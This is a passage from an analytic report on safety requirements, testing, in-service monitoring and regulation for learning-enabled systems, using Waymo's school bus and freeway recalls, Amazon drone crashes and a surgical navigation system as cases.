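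They name four properties to specify for data: relevance to the place of use, accuracy of labels, balance between classes and completeness. In the school bus set, accuracy would include marking when the stop arm retracts, because a label half a second early would teach the model to move too soon by the same amount.

AMLAS assumes that somebody has already identified the system's hazards correctly. York's researchers have published separate system-level guidance, called SACE, which has eight stages, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. AMLAS also focuses on conventional trained models, such as image classifiers, rather than generative ones, so Waymo's Gemini-trained perception network may need other methods.

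### A limit in service

Testing before release can't cover every street, so the developer also has to monitor whether the system meets the requirement in use. The current edition of the UL 4600 standard, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how developers build and maintain a safety case. Its safety performance indicators are measurements with limits, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to respond.

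For school buses, the claim could be that cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 signalling buses. At that rate, the fleet would average 0.4 illegal passes a week over 400 encounters. The table gives the chance of reaching the limit of three in one week.

| True rate of illegal passes | Average per week | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 76% |
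| 1 in 20 | 20 | Almost 100% |

A fleet that barely met the claim would set off a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A serious defect would almost certainly set off the alarm in its first week.

Waymo learned of its first known violation from its own field monitoring, not from a citation. But it took more than five weeks to decide on an update, and in its filing it mentions no limit that would have required earlier action. Agreeing on a limit in advance reduces the temptation to wait for more data.

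The count must not depend entirely on the software it is checking. If a car doesn't recognise a school bus, its log will record neither the encounter nor any violation. The company can compare its logs with citations and school districts' camera records, and have people review a random sample of video from streets where school buses run.

### Who chooses the numbers

None of the standards sets the limit for illegal passes. UL states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Under ISO 21448, the developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target, such as no dangerous behaviour in Y hours of testing. The standard does not specify X or Y.

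ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 to trained components. It has clauses on deriving requirements for these components, managing data and monitoring the components in use. ISO says detailed requirements are not possible because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. The document also leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticises it for defining what developers must achieve without explaining how to verify it.

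ISO began drafting the second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026, and marked PAS 8800 for revision in February.

This flexibility lets developers adapt the standards to different machines, but it also lets a company choose a limit that its product already meets. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on its recall. The human rate is useful context but a poor limit by itself. Five other vehicles illegally passed the bus in the Austin incident, and a fleet that matched those drivers would not be safe enough.

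### The drone that registered a landing in mid-air

When Amazon's drones fell at Pendleton, the hazard was a loss of lift in flight, and the failed assumption was that a lidar reading of zero meant the drone was on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar error on NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false signals as they unfolded, the software registered a landing, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected those signals, but the requirements did not mention them.

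A vehicle-level requirement could read: "The drone shall not switch off its motors until two kinds of evidence indicate contact with the ground. Rain, dust or ice shall not be able to falsify both kinds at once." The evidence could be the drone's height and the motor power needed to hold it up. A second requirement should be that the software attaches an error margin to each height reading and rejects any reading that implies an impossible fall.

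The test is simpler than the one for the school bus because the landing logic appears to be ordinary code. Engineers can feed it a false zero at every metre from 1 to 70 and check each result against the rule, without training data or 3,000 random encounters. They also need to test that the motors still switch off after a rough landing.

Once its drones are in service, Amazon could count every landing on which the lidar and barometer readings differ by more than 10 metres. This would reveal the weakness before it caused a crash.

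ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 cover only road vehicles. Aircraft developers commonly derive requirements for the aircraft and its systems under the guideline ARP4754, then trace the software back to them under DO-178C. This works for landing logic, where a reviewer can connect each line of code to a rule about the motors, but not for a trained cable detector, because none of its parameters corresponds to a particular requirement.

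### The misplaced instrument

The reports about the TruDi navigation system don't establish whether tracking, registration or the learned feature was at fault, so engineers can't yet assign a requirement to the faulty component. They can still write a requirement for the hazard, a display that shows an instrument further from an artery than it is.

A requirement could be that the system shows an error margin at the instrument's tip and warns the surgeon when a marked artery lies within it. If tracking may be wrong by 1.5 millimetres and the software's outline of the artery by 1 millimetre, the artery could be 2.5 millimetres closer than it appears on the display. Testers could measure both errors on model skulls with known dimensions and require the true position to lie within the margin in 95% of measurements. They should count deep targets separately, because registration errors grow with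 depth.

| Requirement | School bus | Drone landing | Surgical navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence before an irreversible action | A second person confirms that the bus isn't signalling | Height and motor power both indicate contact | Surgeon checks a landmark near the target |
| Stated uncertainty | Probability that the bus will move | Error margin on height | Error margin in millimetres |
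| Stay still when in doubt | Yes | No, the drone must keep flying | Only the surgeon can do this |
| Software can block the action | Yes | Yes | No, it can only warn |

The last row shows a limit on what a navigation requirement can achieve. A navigation system can't stop a surgeon's hand the way a planner can keep a car from moving. In a narrow sinus, almost every position may lie within 2.5 millimetres of something important, and a surgeon will learn to ignore a constant warning. Reducing the system's error margin would therefore improve safety more than making the alarm louder.

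### Unknown causes and narrow rules

Fixing known failures does little if most future failures have different causes. Two hypothetical fleets show how much this matters. Both start with ten failures per million miles, drive 100 million miles and perfectly fix every cause of failure they encounter.

| | Fewer, commoner causes | Many rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Each produces a failure once per | 100 million miles | 1 billion miles |
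| Causes found and fixed | 63% | 10% |
| Failures per million miles afterwards | 3.7 | 9.0 |

One requirement for a class can remove many rare causes at once, but generalising doesn't find classes that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore has a separate clause on unknown scenarios, and Liu and colleagues also use their simulated traffic to search for failures nobody specified. They pair this search with a test of basic skills in known situations, like a driving test. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a developer who collects only strange incidents could neglect ordinary driving.

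Investigators who know how an incident turned out are tempted to write narrow rules. RoSPA's *Accident and incident investigation lessons from rocket science* warns that asking "why" repeatedly can lead them to treat a decision as obviously wrong, even if people had made the same decision many times without harm. Investigators can partly correct for this by telling a second team about the hazard, but not the incident, and asking it to list possible causes. If the list omits what happened, the analysis is probably missing other causes too.

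### Conflicts and statistical requirements

Any new requirement can also conflict with an old one. Under the priority rule above, a car stopped for a school bus stays there even if an ambulance comes up behind it. This is defensible because moving could endanger children, but it may delay a patient. Engineers should make that choice before release and test it. The number of pairs of rules grows from 190 with 20 rules to 4,950 with 100, so engineers need software to search for pairs that require opposite actions.

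A trained component may satisfy a requirement only most of the time. Engineers can't demand that a detector recognise every stop arm, but they can limit how often it may fail and add checks that don't depend on it. Popov and colleagues model how failures in perception and driving decisions combine with hazards on the road to cause accidents. They put the average for German drivers at roughly one accident per 100,000 hours.

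Suppose a car meets 100 hazards an hour that require braking. To match that average, it may crash in at most one of every 10 million such hazards. If perception failures may cause half of these crashes, and one overlooked hazard in 1,000 ends in a crash, the detector may overlook at most one hazard in 20,000. Engineers can test whether a detector meets that limit, but the limit depends heavily on the assumed share of overlooked hazards that end in a crash.

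In the model by Popov and colleagues, a car that overlooks a hazard at speed on an open road either detects it late or crashes after an average of only 0.8 seconds. A requirement for the detector therefore has to limit how long it can overlook a hazard, as well as how often.

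## Whether software fixes hold

Engineers can test new software against a requirement before release, but they can't tell whether they fixed the right fault until the software is used on the road. Waymo finished installing its school bus remedy in November 2025, but its cars later passed stopped school buses again. It finished installing its freeway remedy in June 2026, and its cars later entered closed freeway lanes again.

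### School buses after the update

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether Waymo's software update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. "Most" could mean 15 incidents out of 25 or 150 out of 200.

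Local records give a partial count. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by the time of Waymo's recall in December 2025 and 24 by mid-January. Unless the district added older cases, about five happened after every car had the update. These include the event on 12 January in which a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus wasn't signalling. The NTSB also lists an event on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

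Waymo said in December 2025 that the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). In reply to the new query, it said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

If that is complete, the current software is probably much better. Waymo linked 12 citations from a period of about seven weeks to the original fault, and its fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in that time. The fleet probably drove about 80 million miles in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. At the old rate, it would have received about 69 citations. By the rule of three, receiving none would imply, with 95% confidence, that the new rate is at most 3/69, or about 4%, of the old one. This assumes that police and school districts issued tickets as readily as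 before and that the cars met school buses as often per mile.

But the reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, four months after Waymo finished the remedy, so later changes may account for much of the improvement.

### Four explanations for the later incidents

Even if most of the incidents happened after the update, that doesn't prove the update failed, because the fleet drove much further afterwards. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, at roughly 2 million miles a week. There were about 36 school weeks between the update and the query, at up to 4 million miles a week, so the fleet drove up to eight times as far. At eight times the distance, an update that cut the rate of violations by 80% would still leave 1.6 times as many after it as before. If nearly all the later incidents happened before April, the relevant distance is only about three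 times as great, and a majority after the update would imply that it cut the rate by less than about 70%.

More miles are one of several possible explanations, and each would leave different traces in Waymo's data.

| Explanation | Violations per encounter after the update | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo fixed the wrong cause | About the same | Cars still drive past when engineers replay the original incidents with the new software |
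| Several causes produce the same violation | Lower, but not zero | Replays of the original incidents succeed, and later logs show different causes |
| The fleet drove more | Same or lower, while the total rises | Incidents rise in step with encounters |
| People caught more violations | Same or lower on buses that had cameras throughout | Older logs contain similar violations that nobody reported |

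To tell these explanations apart, NHTSA needs the monthly number of encounters with signalling school buses, the software version in each incident and the number of buses with cameras. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo that the agency would look for similar incidents, but Waymo's count is among the figures that have been kept confidential.

The public evidence best supports a mixture of several causes and more driving. The remote assistant's error, not the recalled fault, caused at least one later violation. According to NHTSA's recall file, the November release also contained "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so Waymo probably knew of other weaknesses. More cameras on buses are a plausible contributor, since the bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, but no public count shows how many buses had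 them before and after the update.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June remedy was supposed to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones. Rivers reports that its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

The last three were probably the cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits 9 November better. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

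From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, under both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had recurred after corrective action in the spring. Waymo then stopped all its driverless freeway trips, which it had offered in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

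On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV has given no date for lifting its restriction.

Thirteen Waymo cars entered closed construction zones in April and May, and 11 incidents followed the remedy. These counts make it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Determining whether the remedy reduced the rate would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

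The dates of the incidents are also odd. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, so if the 11 incidents had been spread evenly up to 9 November, about eight would have happened before October. None from that period appear in the recall coverage. A later software release may have weakened the June fix, the cars may have encountered more closures in the autumn, or Waymo may have reviewed incidents only from 1 October. Searching the September releases would help only if the first explanation is right.

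The November recall is also wider than the June one. It covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while in June NHTSA listed only the fifth. Waymo evidently didn't see the sixth generation's newer sensors and computers as enough reason to exclude those cars.

### Autopilot after its recall

Tesla's December 2023 software remedy for Autopilot had to change how drivers behaved. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, because updated cars had continued to crash and the agency's own tests of them had raised concerns. NHTSA later cited 20 crashes involving updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.

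Waymo owns its cars and can install a change on all of them, but a Tesla could receive the update without having the new safeguards switched on. NHTSA would need to know how many cars received the update and how many miles they were driven with each safeguard on. Twenty crashes show that the problem continued, but not whether it became rarer. The query was still open in late 2025, long after NHTSA's eight-month target for such reviews.

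### Catching a bad release

In regression testing, engineers run a new version through situations that earlier versions handled correctly, to check that nothing has got worse. The easiest way is to replay recorded sensor data, but a recording doesn't change in response to what the car does. If the old software drove past a school bus and the new software stops, the recording will keep showing the view from a moving car. Engineers then need a simulator that redraws the scene from the car's new position and gives other road users plausible reactions. Regression tests are also limited to finding problems that occur in the scenarios they include.

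A staged release limits the damage from whatever testing missed. The company installs the new version on a few cars, compares them with the rest of the fleet and extends it to more cars only if the results are good. The table gives the chance of at least one illegal pass in the first week, assuming the whole fleet encounters signalling school buses 400 times a week.

| Share of fleet updated | Encounters | Fault in 5% of encounters | Fault in 0.5% of encounters |
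|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 40 | 87% | 18% |
| 100% | 400 | Almost 100% | 87% |

Releasing new software to only a few cars at first limits the risk to the public but reveals few faults, so this stage has to last long enough for the cars to meet the situations where a fault would show. Waymo took about four weeks to broadly deploy the software with the school bus fault, and the first violation it knows of came only after that. Before then, the updated cars had either met few signalling buses or passed some without anybody noticing.

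If a staged release reveals a problem, the company can roll the cars back to the previous version of the software. This is faster than writing a new fix, and engineers already know how the old version behaves. But a rollback removes every other improvement in the new release, and the old version may not work with newer maps. Waymo's recall report on the school bus fault doesn't mention whether the company considered returning to the software from before August.

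### Why a retrained fix spreads

Retraining makes regression testing harder because the change isn't confined to the situation that engineers wanted to fix. Suppose training on school bus scenes changes a model's parameters from θ to θ + Δ. For a small change, the model's output f for any other scene x shifts by approximately

∇f_θ(x) · Δ,

where ∇f_θ(x) measures how sensitive that output is to each parameter. The shift is zero only if the parameters that changed have no effect on scene x or if their effects cancel out. Engineers can make Δ smaller by adjusting only part of the model, and can mix older examples into the training data to discourage unwanted changes, but neither method guarantees that other scenes stay the same.

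A retrained model can have a better total score than the old one and still fail in scenes that the old one passed. For example, if the old model fails in 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the retrained one fails in 70, retraining may have fixed 60 failures and introduced 30 new ones. Engineers should therefore list every scene that the old model passed and the retrained one fails, and block the release if any of these failures is serious, such as driving towards a person.

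A hand-written rule is easier to confine, though it may still depend on a trained detector. Waymo hasn't said whether it changed the ranking by hand or by training in its school bus remedy. Because it released other school bus changes at the same time, even a fall in violations wouldn't show which change had worked.

### Approval before or after release

American car companies don't need NHTSA's approval before they change driving software. They release an update and have to recall it if it has a safety defect. Waymo decided on its school bus update on 30 October 2025 and had installed it in every car before it filed the recall, so NHTSA could examine the update only after it was in use.

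After the December 2024 crashes in Oregon, Amazon needed FAA approval for its changes to altitude sensing before it could resume deliveries. The FAA approved them on 12 March 2025, according to DroneXL, and Amazon then resumed deliveries, ending a pause of about two months. No public account links a later crash to a false altitude reading, which is encouraging. But the company has made few deliveries and hasn't explained the repair in detail, so outsiders can't judge how well it deals with dust or ice.

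Makers of medical devices can get FDA approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, the methods and limits it will use to test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can release changes that stay within it without a new application. A change outside the plan, or one that fails its tests, may need a separate review.

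A plan for software that outlines arteries on a scan might allow retraining with images from new scanners. It could require the retrained software's outline to be within 1 millimetre of an expert's in 95% of test cases, with no loss of accuracy for any scanner already in use. It wouldn't allow the maker to add a feature that guides the surgeon's hand.

| | Who checks a change before release | Main weakness |
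|---|---|---|
| Car software in the United States | The company | The public may encounter the fault first |
| Amazon's altitude-sensing changes | The company and the FAA | A useful repair may have to wait |
| Medical device with a change control plan | The company, under limits the FDA agreed earlier | The tests may omit an unexpected side effect |

An FDA-style plan has an advantage for learning-enabled systems because the maker must commit to pass marks before it knows how the retrained model performs. But it might not have caught Waymo's school bus fault unless the tests of the new prediction method had included school buses.

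Approving every car update individually would also delay repairs. If Waymo's update had taken 86 days, the time between Amazon's crashes and the FAA's approval, it would have reached the first cars in late January 2026. Until then, Waymo would have had to run its cars with a known fault or keep them away from school buses.

### Changing where the car may drive

Narrowing the ODD is often the quickest way to remove a danger. Waymo's interim limits after the San Antonio flood reached all affected vehicles the same day, according to NHTSA. The company has also restricted freeway driving after each group of incursions into construction zones.

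| | Narrow the operating conditions | Change the software |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Hours or days | Usually weeks or longer |
| Effect on other driving | Small, apart from changed routes | Potentially wide, especially after retraining |
| How to verify it | Check that cars stay out of the excluded conditions | Test many varied encounters |
| Cost | Lost service | Engineering and testing |
| Underlying fault | Remains | Goes away if the diagnosis is right |

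A freeway restriction is reliable because a car can tell from its map whether it is on a freeway. Weather limits are less reliable, since a flood can appear outside the area the forecast covered. Restrictions are even harder to apply to school buses, because the buses stop on ordinary streets throughout a city.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. In a memo dated 20 November 2025, the district counted five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November, although some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update. School Transportation News reports that Waymo disagreed with the request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo still declined to suspend service when it announced its recall in December, and that it considered its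 fixes sufficient.

Waymo had a reasonable argument against a full suspension during the requested hours, which add up to more than eight a day. Human drivers, who have more injury crashes, would have made many of the trips instead. But the company could have offered a narrower temporary restriction, such as avoiding streets near bus stops when the district's buses were due. The violations in January suggest that this would have been justified.

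The difficult decision for freeways is when to lift the restriction. In June, Waymo began resuming freeway driving only nine days after it started installing the fix, and before it had updated every car. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards, but it hasn't published a numerical standard for reliability.

Waymo can gather some of that evidence while the restriction lasts. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To show that its cars wrongly enter at most one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without a failure, by the rule of three. If 50 test cars each passed four closures a night, they would reach 3,000 in 15 nights, though many would be repeats.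 Whenever a specialist took over, engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done next and count an entry into the closed lane as a failure.

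## Laws and approval rules for the three sectors

Waymo must convince California regulators that its cars can handle construction zones before the cars return to the state's freeways. No federal rule required it to prove anything similar before those cars first carried passengers. Delivery drones and surgical robots need a federal agency's permission before commercial use, but that permission rarely depends on a test of their trained components.

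### Self-certification and the Cybercab

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the performance requirements set by NHTSA. The agency can check afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards were designed mainly around human drivers. They cover things like lights and stopping distances, but none tests whether software can drive.

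In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in cars that no human will drive, though these cars would still have to stop within the same distance. According to a review by the law firm Covington (2026), the standard doesn't cover whether a car brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA treats as a separate question. The Uber car in Tempe could have passed a stopping-distance test, because its brakes worked but its software failed to use them in time.

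Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in it in Austin, having told NHTSA that the car met all "applicable" standards. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards don't apply. Tesla could argue, for example, that a rule about the driver's mirrors is meaningless in a car without a driver. NHTSA is rewriting several such rules but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

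Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, instead applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards and received it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). This kind of exemption lets a company charge for rides, but only in limited numbers and for a limited time. NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and that the exemption is in the public interest.

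The agency can also attach conditions. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new system in which the agency first authorises limited operations and later changes the terms as the software develops or safety problems arise. This suits a learning-enabled system better than a single decision for the life of the vehicle. But a company that certifies its own cars, as Tesla did, does not go through that system. The Cybercab audit may settle whether Tesla's self-certification was lawful, but it will probably reveal little about how well the car drives.

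### Federal proposals on driving ability

In December 2020, NHTSA published *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, a request for comments. It still has no binding standard for how an automated system must drive. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety advocates had objected that a voluntary programme wasn't enough.

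NHTSA started work on performance requirements in March 2026 and planned to publish its first request for comments in October. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, released in September, includes this work but creates no new duties itself, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

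By law, a federal standard must be practicable and objective. Morrison told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). That is straightforward for stopping distance, but harder for software that fails only sometimes. A car that illegally passes 5% of stopped school buses has about a 60% chance of completing ten independent test runs without a violation (0.95¹⁰). A company could also train its software on the published test. An objective standard could reduce both problems by requiring many runs, drawing their conditions at random from a published range and setting a maximum number of failures.

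Claims Journal presents the planned requirements as a response to incidents such as Waymo's failures around construction zones and school buses. That link is plausible, but NHTSA's July notice about the work mentions neither type of failure.

A bill in Congress would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to include:

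- the hardware, software and ODD;
- the hazard analysis;
- the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria;
- an explanation of how the system meets listed competencies, including responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

Under the bill, NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked. The bill would also require quarterly mileage reports, which NHTSA has repeatedly declined to demand, for at least five years. In exchange, companies would get more time to report crashes, and California could no longer require its own reports on the crashes the bill covers.

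The bill's sponsor introduced it two months after Waymo's school bus recall. The bill's mention of school buses may reflect that recall, but it doesn't refer to any specific incident. In the spring, a House committee left the bill out of its large transport package, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). The package does include a safety case requirement for automated lorries.

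### California's permits

California requires a company to get permits before its cars drive themselves on public roads. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's utilities commission decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers.

Permits let the state act faster than federal regulators can through a defect investigation. The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks after the San Francisco dragging, and restricted Waymo's freeway driving within days of the last known incursions. Both decisions have documented links to particular incidents, but each applied to one company and set no rule for other companies.

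Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, applies to every operator. Police had been unable to give an ordinary traffic ticket to a car without a driver, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The law also requires an emergency telephone line and gives a company two minutes to direct its cars away from an area that emergency services have closed. The DMV's newest regulations implement these duties and open testing to heavy lorries.

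The emergency provisions plausibly grew out of complaints that San Francisco's firefighters made about robotaxis in 2023. The December 2025 power cut, which came more than a year after the law passed, showed why an emergency line needs enough staff to answer calls.

### Britain, the EU and the United Nations

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car can legally drive itself without a person monitoring it. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

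After a failure, the UK government will be able to demand information, fine the company, or suspend its authorisation. Specialist inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Cruise's incomplete reports about the dragging are a good example of what this offence is meant to prevent, though the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland had recommended the offence in January 2022, 21 months before the crash.

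Most of this system isn't operating yet. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A national authority checks the manufacturer's safety evidence, audits its safety management and may run its own tests. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events and regularly report on the vehicles' performance. As adopted, the rules covered only small production runs.

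The regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, well below the rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to run for 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the limit, or 750 million miles at that speed. Waymo's driverless fleet had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on simulation, track tests and argument before approval, and in-service reports are needed to check whether the argument was right.

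On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving. One is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU's members, and the other also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both sets cover driving performance, safety management, the credibility of the manufacturer's testing, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour.

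Neither set of rules changes American law by itself. Covington notes that NHTSA would first have to write its own regulation, a slow and uncertain process. Countries that approve vehicles before sale have six months after being notified of a new UN regulation to object to it, so that version was not yet in force in early December.

### Drones and Part 108

An American company currently needs several FAA approvals to deliver parcels by drone beyond its pilots' sight. Amazon, for example, has an air-carrier certificate and exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. The FAA can therefore examine a particular aircraft and its operating area, and can require approval of a repair, as it did after the two drones fell in Oregon. That requirement has a documented link to the incident, but it applied only to Amazon.

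Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace much of this case-by-case work with standard permits and certificates. A drone's manufacturer would test it against industry standards that the FAA accepts, then declare that it complies. This would bring drones closer to the self-certification used for American cars, although operators would still need FAA permission to fly.

Congress set deadlines of September 2024 for the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule and 7 December 2026 for the final version. The FAA missed the first deadline by almost 11 months. The White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July, and it was still unpublished on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

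Private pilots object most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rule. In some airspace, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Drone makers have reason to prefer relying on broadcasts, because a radio receiver is simpler to test than a trained detector of distant aircraft. But the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft would then have to spot the drone by eye. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it. If a light aircraft at 100 knots and a drone at 67 mph approach head-on, they close about a kilometre in that time, and a delivery drone is very hard to see at that distance.

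The FAA reopened comments on this part of the rule in January 2026, three months after two Amazon drones hit the crane in Tolleson. The crashes may have prompted that decision, since pilots had cited them in opposing Part 108, but no public document establishes a connection. The right-of-way rule wouldn't have prevented the crashes, because neither a crane nor a household cable broadcasts its position. Ryan also reports that the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

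In the EU, most delivery flights need an authorisation from a national authority, based on an assessment of the risk to people on the ground and other aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done more than most regulators to specify what evidence a trained component needs. Its guidance on "learning assurance" has developers define the conditions the component must handle, show that the training and test data cover them, and verify that the finished model still behaves as intended on the aircraft's computer. EASA turned these ideas into a first formal proposal in November 2025, which is not binding. In the case of Amazon's cable strikes, this approach would require the company to state whether its detector had to recognise household cables, and to show that its data included enough examples of them.

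### Surgical devices

Most surgical robots and navigation systems reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

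Clearing a device by comparing it with an earlier product saves makers from repeating large trials for small changes, but it sets no fixed limit on harm. Suppose a program that outlines arteries can be 1 percentage point less accurate than its predecessor and still count as equivalent. After five such clearances, the newest version could be 5 points less accurate than the original. A robot that clips and cuts by itself would probably face a more demanding review, because no similar device is on sale to compare it with.

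In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the software in use. FDA guidance isn't binding, but the agency will probably question a maker that ignores it. By then the FDA had been receiving reports about the TruDi navigation system for more than three years, but no public evidence connects them to the guidance.

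European device law has a clearer link to an incident. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. The scandal broke in 2010, and EU officials cited it when they proposed stricter rules. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 now requires unannounced inspections of manufacturers at least once every five years. The same risk of deception applies to any evidence a company prepares for its own inspector, including test data for a trained model, although this case did not involve software.

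Under the same regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body has to certify most higher-risk devices before sale. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if a patient dies.

The EU's AI Act adds duties on data quality, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy for AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. These duties were due to apply in August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft are largely outside these provisions, though regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for them.

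### What the rules don't ask of trained components

| Rules | Evidence before service | Consequences of a failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars | Manufacturer certifies the physical vehicle | Crash reports, investigation, recall | In force; driving standard in preparation |
| California cars | Company obtains state permits | State can restrict or suspend them | In force |
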